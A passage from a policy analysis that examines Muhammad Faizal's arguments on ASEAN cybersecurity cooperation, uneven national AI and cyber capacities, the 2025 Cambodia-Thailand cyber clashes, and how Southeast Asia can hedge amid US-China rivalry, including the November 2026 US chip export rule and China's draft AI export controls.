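Under the first step, the neighbour's civilian and military response teams would already have trained together, so its national CERT would know whom to call in the armed forces when a warning came through the Regional CERT. The second step would help if the neighbour asked for assistance. One of the UN norms concerns responding to such requests, and a military that had worked through the checklist would already have decided who could approve help and what it could offer. Under the third step, military teams could post technical traces of the rootkit on the malware platform and compare findings through ACICE's contacts.

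All of this would save time, but the neighbouring country would still need people who can search the network, and it might not have enough of them.

### How large the gaps are

Independent evidence in the table below supports Faizal's premise that national capacities are very uneven. The ranks come from the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British firm, as reported by Cruz (2025) in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. The information on the state of national AI policy comes from the OECD's December 2025 assessment. The laws are those that ASEAN lists in its cybersecurity strategy, with Myanmar's added from the *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, which ASEAN (2026) published in July.

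| Country | AI readiness rank (of 195) | National AI policy | Cybersecurity or critical infrastructure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | Framework established | In place |
| Thailand | 32 | Strategy adopted | In place |
| Malaysia | 37 | Framework established | In place |
| Indonesia | 42 | Strategy adopted | Presidential regulation |
| Philippines | 49 | Strategy adopted | Bill pending |
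| Vietnam | 57 | Framework established | In place |
| Brunei | 94 | Strategy in preparation | In place |
| Cambodia | 118 | Strategy in preparation | Draft |
| Laos | 130 | Strategy in preparation | Draft |
| Myanmar | 173 | Early discussions | Passed in 2025 |
| Timor-Leste | 180 | Not assessed | None listed |

Skills are even more concentrated. According to the OECD, Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, Malaysia has 0.5, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have about 0.2 each. Singapore also received 80% of the venture capital invested in ASEAN's AI companies between 2015 and 2024. Computing is less concentrated in Singapore, which has attracted $9 billion of investment in AI-ready data centres compared with Malaysia's $25 billion, but commercial data centres do not give a government more people to defend its networks. At the other extreme, only 34% of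 Timor-Leste's population used the internet in 2023, according to a UN estimate cited in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*.

These figures mostly cover AI, and a country's readiness to use AI is an imperfect guide to how well it can defend against cyberattacks. Vietnam ranks 57th for AI readiness, but it scored 99.74 in the UN telecommunications agency's 2024 cybersecurity index, placing it in the top group with four other Southeast Asian countries, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam ranked in leading group of cybersecurity countries*. Rankings can also change quickly. Cambodia rose from 145th to 118th for AI readiness in a year, according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026).

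Manantan, whose evidence is closer to Faizal's subject, studied Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam through interviews and a workshop where officials responded to a simulated attack. The Philippines, for instance, is putting the UN norms into practice in phases because it lacks staff and institutional capacity. It reported needing more capacity for the norms on protecting critical infrastructure and responding to requests for assistance, the two norms that a cross-border attack like the one imagined above would test most.

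Regional bodies have been working on these gaps for years. According to ASEAN's strategy, centres in Thailand and Singapore had trained 2,741 and 2,033 officials respectively by mid-2025. These totals are respectable, but attendance is weak evidence that networks became safer.

### Applying the argument to AI governance

The weakest-link argument is less convincing for AI governance in general. A hospital in Singapore does not become less safe because Laos has no AI strategy. There are exceptions, such as deepfakes made in a country with weak enforcement and aimed at people elsewhere.

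The stronger reason to help less prepared members is that they may hold back common rules. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025) warns that if Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos fall further behind, the region will take longer to be ready for binding regulation. Trajano, who also works at RSIS, wanted Singapore to lead by adopting binding rules. Vietnam moved first, passing an AI law in December 2025 that began to take effect in March 2026. A capable member can therefore act before the region is ready, although its neighbours may then have to adapt to its rules.

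Others have reached conclusions similar to Faizal's. In *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend that countries with advanced AI sectors share knowledge with those at earlier stages. According to the OECD, ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 already sets out actions suited to each country's circumstances, with governments placing themselves at one of three levels of policy maturity.

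### Secrecy and different ideas of security

Ang and Muhammad Faizal acknowledged in 2024 that threat information is harder to share in defence than in civilian life because militaries guard it closely. The UNC3886 case supports this point. Singapore named the group publicly in July 2025 but withheld the details until February 2026 to protect the operation, though it may have warned its neighbours privately. But during the operation, the most useful facts would have been those Singapore had most reason to keep off a platform open to every ASEAN military.

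Governments also disagree about what they are defending. Manantan found that all five countries in his study emphasise the norms on critical infrastructure, misuse of technology and cybercrime, while national politics creates difficulties for those on human rights. Cooperation should therefore be easier on hardware and software than on cognitive defence. Two governments can agree that a rootkit is malicious and still disagree about whether a video criticising the government is disinformation or legitimate speech. This is a problem for Faizal's argument, because AI-generated influence operations, the subject of his work with Ang, are in the area where governments find it hardest to agree.

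### The Cambodia-Thailand cyber clashes

Distrust became a practical problem in 2025. On 28 May Cambodian and Thai soldiers exchanged fire at their disputed border. In June a Cambodian hacker group, AnonSecKh, launched dozens of attacks that flooded Thai government and military websites with traffic, and Cambodia reported that a Thai group was targeting Cambodian government sites. In July, according to Manantan, hackers took hundreds of gigabytes of sensitive data from Cambodian agencies. Fake news also circulated, some of which reportedly used AI to imitate Cambodian leaders' voices.

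Faizal wrote about the dispute that summer in *Cyber Clashes Between Cambodia and Thailand Threaten ASEAN Stability*, published in Modern Diplomacy. He noted that it was hard to tell whether states or independent nationalists were behind the attacks. He saw a possible benefit if hacking satisfied nationalist feeling without armed conflict. But the tensions had already damaged cooperation against online scam centres. He asked how the two countries could keep sharing information meaningfully through the Regional CERT, and recognised that following the UN norms would mean giving up some options for retaliation.

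Limited contact did continue. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025) lists both countries among the participants in a regional drill in October 2025, the first exercise in which response teams used the Regional CERT's new information-sharing channel. This is encouraging, but drills use invented scenarios, so nobody has to reveal a real weakness to a rival.

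Faizal does not return to the clashes in the 2026 paper, which leaves a gap in its argument. The weakest-link argument depends on members wanting each other to be well defended. A government that expects its neighbour to attack may prefer that neighbour's defences to stay weak, and will not want to describe its own. Manantan judges that the hacks were limited in scale, so a more serious conflict would probably damage cooperation more. Members could still share information about criminals and about flaws in widely used products without disclosing where they are vulnerable.

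### Whether Singapore's experience transfers

Singapore had prepared for an attack like UNC3886's for years. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said that government agencies wrote a classified cyber defence doctrine in 2020, which sets out what public bodies and companies should do in an incident. They practised it for several years before first using it in a real operation. The telecoms operators also found the intruders themselves. In a country whose operators lacked that skill, the government might not have known about the attack.

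Some of this is easy to copy, since any government can write down who does what, keep a list of contacts and rehearse. Cambodia's prime minister already chairs a Digital Security Committee that brings together the ministries for defence, telecommunications, the interior and foreign affairs. But poorer members cannot easily keep 100 specialists on one case for eleven months.

Faizal accepts that resources limit what each country can do, so he wants regional initiatives to narrow the gaps. However, his three steps mainly connect existing defenders. They would probably help Malaysia or Vietnam, which already have such people, more than Laos, which is still building the technical capacity of its national response team. The poorest members need staff, training and equipment first, and Singapore's contribution to the Regional CERT, about $1 million a year for the whole region, will not buy much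 of that.

A shared team that could travel to a member under attack would address the shortage more directly. Faizal does not propose one, but ASEAN's new strategy leaves room for it. The strategy calls for better coordination of technical assistance in a crisis and lists a feasibility study on regional crisis response as a potential initiative.

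## Dealing with US-China technological rivalry

Faizal has written about US-China technological rivalry since 2020, and his view has become gloomier. At first he mainly looked for ways Southeast Asian countries could protect themselves while trading with both powers. By 2025 he was warning that some of these precautions could provoke one side.

### Neutrality and technationalism

In *The Intersection of Emergent Technologies and Geopolitics*, an April 2020 RSIS working paper about Singapore, he argued that a small state buying new technology has to consider geopolitics as well as specifications and price, and that staying neutral involves trade-offs. A government that buys a cheap Chinese 5G network, for instance, might lose some of Washington's trust. He added that small states cannot easily copy each other's way of balancing the powers, because they differ in their appetite for risk, use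 of technology, geography and economic ties. These differences make it hard to give ASEAN as a whole advice that is both specific and useful.

Seven months later, he and his RSIS colleague Dymples Leong tried to do so in *Impact Of US-China Technationalism On ASEAN*, published in The ASEAN Post. They used "technationalism" to mean mercantilist conduct in which a great power advances its own security, economy and values at its rival's expense, and uses trade and technology for economic warfare. They saw this in "America First", in "Made in China 2025", and in the two governments' measures against each other's companies.

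Faizal and Leong proposed four remedies:

- Southeast Asian countries, which together are a large user of 4G and 5G, should have a stronger collective voice on technology and cybersecurity standards. One example is "security by design", which means building protection into a product from the start.
- They should move more of their technology supply chains into the region as a hedge. Hedging here means keeping useful ties with both powers while reducing dependence on either, to limit the harm if relations worsen.
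- They should build up home-grown capability in strategic areas such as telecommunications and AI.
- They should work out their own interests and values, and not adopt the ideology of either power.

The two authors conceded that this might not work for every country. Home-grown AI is probably the hardest part. In APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes Malaysia's attempt, a ten-year, $250 million agreement with the chip designer Arm, which will provide designs, licences and know-how. The agreement could move Malaysia beyond assembling and testing chips, but the country would still depend on a foreign company's technology. For most members, "home-grown" AI will probably still rely on foreign technology, but with suppliers chosen more carefully.

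### Technology companies and small partnerships

Staying neutral between governments does not end a country's dependence on technology companies. In *At SLD 2023, ASEAN Defense Officials Must Tackle Tech Issues*, published in The Diplomat, Faizal noted that Microsoft, SpaceX and commercial drone suppliers were heavily involved in the war in Ukraine. The companies' interests had matched Ukraine's so far, but he doubted that other states could count on this, particularly small markets and countries that are not liberal democracies. Many ASEAN members are one or both. He also warned that backing up vital data in overseas data centres, though a sensible precaution in wartime, creates another dependency.

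The same article discusses "minilaterals", which are partnerships between a few countries. They can help a small state build capacity, but a rival power may see them as preparations for conflict. His main example is AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. AUKUS is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but its second pillar covers technologies such as AI, cyber capabilities and undersea drones.

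In *AUKUS Pillar II and relations between Australia and Asean*, Muhammad Faizal (2023) suggested that Southeast Asia could gain from Pillar II. Commercial firms might share lessons and less sensitive applications, for example to secure the communications link between ASEAN's defence ministers. But the new capabilities would strengthen AUKUS against China and could make people in the region worry more about a conflict. He wanted Australia to promise to follow the UN cyber norms and to keep its undersea systems from disrupting shipping or data cables.

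He expected the United States to need more convincing, because it feared that technology shared with third countries would reach its rivals. The United States later gave that fear as its reason for restricting chip sales to four ASEAN members.

### The security dilemma in cyberspace

In May 2024 Faizal argued in The Diplomat that the United States and China faced a security dilemma in cyberspace, in which each side's defensive preparations prompted the other to make its own. A state preparing for cyber conflict may have to penetrate another's networks to develop offensive tools or to stop attacks at their source. A country that discovers the intrusion has little way of knowing whether its purpose is defensive.

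He noted that a US official had accused China of moving from espionage to positioning itself inside American critical infrastructure, while China had accused the United States of breaking into Huawei's servers since 2009. China also created a separate Cyberspace Force in April 2024, perhaps partly in response to US cyber exercises with allies. These events are consistent with a security dilemma, but also with a state preparing to attack.

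Faizal proposes that ASEAN promote the eleven UN cyber norms to the United States and China as well as to its own members. He hopes this would discourage stronger countries from dictating the rules and help keep Southeast Asia from becoming a theatre for their cyber conflict. ASEAN could raise the norms in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that includes both powers, and through its military cyber centres.

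He admitted that this would be difficult. Nobody can enforce the norms, and the major powers disagree about which of them should be universal. They also apply double standards. Western governments rightly criticise Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine, he wrote, but people in the West pay less attention to whether Ukraine's "patriotic hacking" breaks the same norms. ASEAN's credibility also suffers because its members differ in digital maturity and because Myanmar's participation in defence meetings has drawn criticism.

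Promoting the norms is still worthwhile, mainly because it takes few resources and gives small states an agreed standard to cite when they complain. However, a complaint has little effect unless it names the state responsible, and neutral governments often avoid naming one, as Singapore did with UNC3886.

### When a hedge provokes a response

In May 2025 ASEAN adopted a long-term plan, *ASEAN 2045: Our Shared Future*, which includes cooperation on cybersecurity and on addressing the misuse of AI. Faizal discussed the plan a month later in *Geopolitical Challenges to the Cybersecurity Goals of the ASEAN 2045 Vision*, published in Modern Diplomacy. ASEAN prefers to cooperate with all outside partners, but he warned that Western powers and their Asian allies would become concerned and take countermeasures if members worked with China or Russia on digital trade, technology or cybersecurity as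 a hedge.

This complicates his advice from 2020. A hedge is supposed to protect against a loss, but here it makes the loss more likely. He and Leong had already seen part of the problem. They wrote that the United States might come to regard the region as a weak link, and that either power might treat a successful local technology company as a proxy for the other. China could retaliate too, as it had against Australia during the pandemic.

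Faizal's evidence in 2025 came mostly from speeches at that year's Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had warned that economic cooperation with China could complicate American defence decisions. Faizal read this as a caution about ASEAN's plan to upgrade its free trade agreement with China, which covers the digital economy. This is plausible, though a warning in a speech is weaker than an actual countermeasure.

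By the next dialogue he was more pessimistic. In Modern Diplomacy's *23rd IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), he noted Hegseth's view that alliances should rest on "the realities of power and interests". Faizal wrote that applying this view to cyberspace could contradict the UN norms that ASEAN endorsed in 2018. Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said that the region was neither for nor against either power but "pro-ASEAN". Faizal thought this position would get harder to maintain, and he already treated the Philippines as an exception because of its closer alliance with the United States.

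In 2020 he hoped that Southeast Asia could act as a bridge between two blocs, but he later advised its governments to prepare for the political, economic and cyber effects of rising tensions or war between the major powers.

### Noor's case for working with China

Noor reached a more optimistic conclusion in Carnegie China's *ASEAN-China Digital Cooperation* (December 2025). She called disengagement from China a "nonstarter", because Chinese technology is already part of Southeast Asian economies. Huawei has been in the region for more than twenty years, and Alibaba's Lazada and TikTok Shop have up to half of the e-commerce market in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines.

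Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman warns that the United States may coerce countries into avoiding Chinese products, as it has tried to do with subsea cables. Overreliance on China could also weaken ASEAN in a crisis, such as one in the South China Sea. Faizal therefore wants cooperation to continue under closer technical, security and political scrutiny. He also wants ASEAN to present a "united front" to China while working with it to develop rules for AI and study AI's effects on emerging economies.

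Noor and Faizal both favour unity and reject choosing a side. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the American reaction. Noor treats US pressure as a risk to manage while cooperation deepens, whereas Faizal thinks deeper cooperation is likely to increase the pressure. Her argument is stronger on commerce, where leaving would be very expensive. His warning applies more to her proposal for joint AI rules, which would be a visible political choice and could be postponed with little harm.

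The choice has become more visible since she wrote. According to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), Washington wants the region to join Pax Silica, its project for an AI supply chain without China, while Beijing wants its neighbours to join its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, said that such pressure was not new, but that the two powers were now much more willing to apply it in public.

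### US chip controls

American policy on advanced AI chips has changed direction several times since the start of 2025:

- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that placed most ASEAN members in a middle tier, with access to advanced US chips up to a cap.
- In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
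- In January 2026 the department eased a restriction on China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule, officials would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case, where they had previously presumed denial.
- On 31 May 2026 the department clarified that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023, so it was not a new rule.

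The most important change for Southeast Asia is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is binding, although the US Commerce Department may still revise it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips also require a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the country-based requirement, subject to reporting.

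The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the rule describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". She adds that the House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access and that senators are seeking tougher controls, but these bills are not law.

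By 26 November, Nvidia had halted chip shipments to the region, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and that analysts feared closer scrutiny would slow the sector.

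These events support Faizal's prediction of a Western response, but the rule targets the business of renting American computing power in data centres to Chinese companies. ASEAN governments did not set out to provoke Washington by cooperating with Beijing. The lesson for them is harsher than the one he drew, because private companies can trigger countermeasures that affect a whole country. Even Thailand, a US treaty ally, needs the licences.

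The rule's timing also fits his and Leong's account of technology as a tool of rivalry. The administration issued it as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes such action against Beijing before the two meet. Southeast Asia's access to chips can therefore depend on negotiations in which the region takes no part.

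Faizal's earlier worry about companies has also become more pressing. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemptions could give American cloud firms an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand. A rule aimed at China may leave Thailand more dependent on a few US companies.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

China's recent measures are mostly proposals. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government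 functions. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine work by the commerce ministry and does not target any particular country.

One part of China's AI export controls, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft also distinguishes between transferring technology and providing access to it, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models.

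A Thai company that uses a Chinese chatbot online would therefore probably notice little change. The controls could matter more to a firm that wants to acquire the underlying technology and build on it, the kind of capability Faizal and Leong wanted the region to develop. The draft is relevant to Noor's approach because it shows that China, too, can decide how much cooperation to allow. It is much too early to call the draft a Chinese equivalent of the US chip rule, because it may change and nobody has seen how officials would apply it.

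### Whether members can hedge together

In *ASEAN must strike a balanced AI relationship with China*, Forbes and Maughan (2026) recommend that ASEAN hedge by sourcing AI infrastructure from several ecosystems and investing in its own capability. Faizal and Leong proposed something similar. This is good advice for a country that can afford it, but ASEAN members start from very different positions.

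*Digital Integration under Pressure*, by the Stockholm think tank ISDP, gives examples from Southeast Asia. Huawei led the construction of Cambodia's 5G network and became the country's first authorised cloud provider after the United States and the European Union withdrew technology support. Singapore has spread its purchases among suppliers and hosts both American cloud services and Chinese technology companies. In tariff talks, the United States has also pressed Cambodia, Malaysia and Thailand to avoid digital services taxes and rules that disadvantage US firms.

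ISDP adds that hedging may be harder in digital integration than elsewhere, because systems have to work together. If some members follow Chinese standards and others American ones, each may have a reasonable national policy while the region ends up with two incompatible networks. Respondents to a survey by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute were also split, with 52% saying they would choose China and 48% the United States if forced to align, according to The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026).

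Governments first responded to the November chip rule individually. Angelica Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore was discussing the details with US authorities and did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Each government had good reason to protect its own chip supply, but if Singapore wins easier access because of its reputation, its neighbours may be worse off.

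ASEAN members can hedge and still be united if unity means sharing rules for dealing with suppliers, without requiring every member to choose the same suppliers. The four affected members could, for instance, agree on how data centres should identify their customers and offer this to Washington in return for faster licences. That would give them a specific request to make through Faizal and Leong's collective voice on standards. But Malaysia would probably lose some Chinese customers, and Beijing could see the agreement as ASEAN enforcing American policy.
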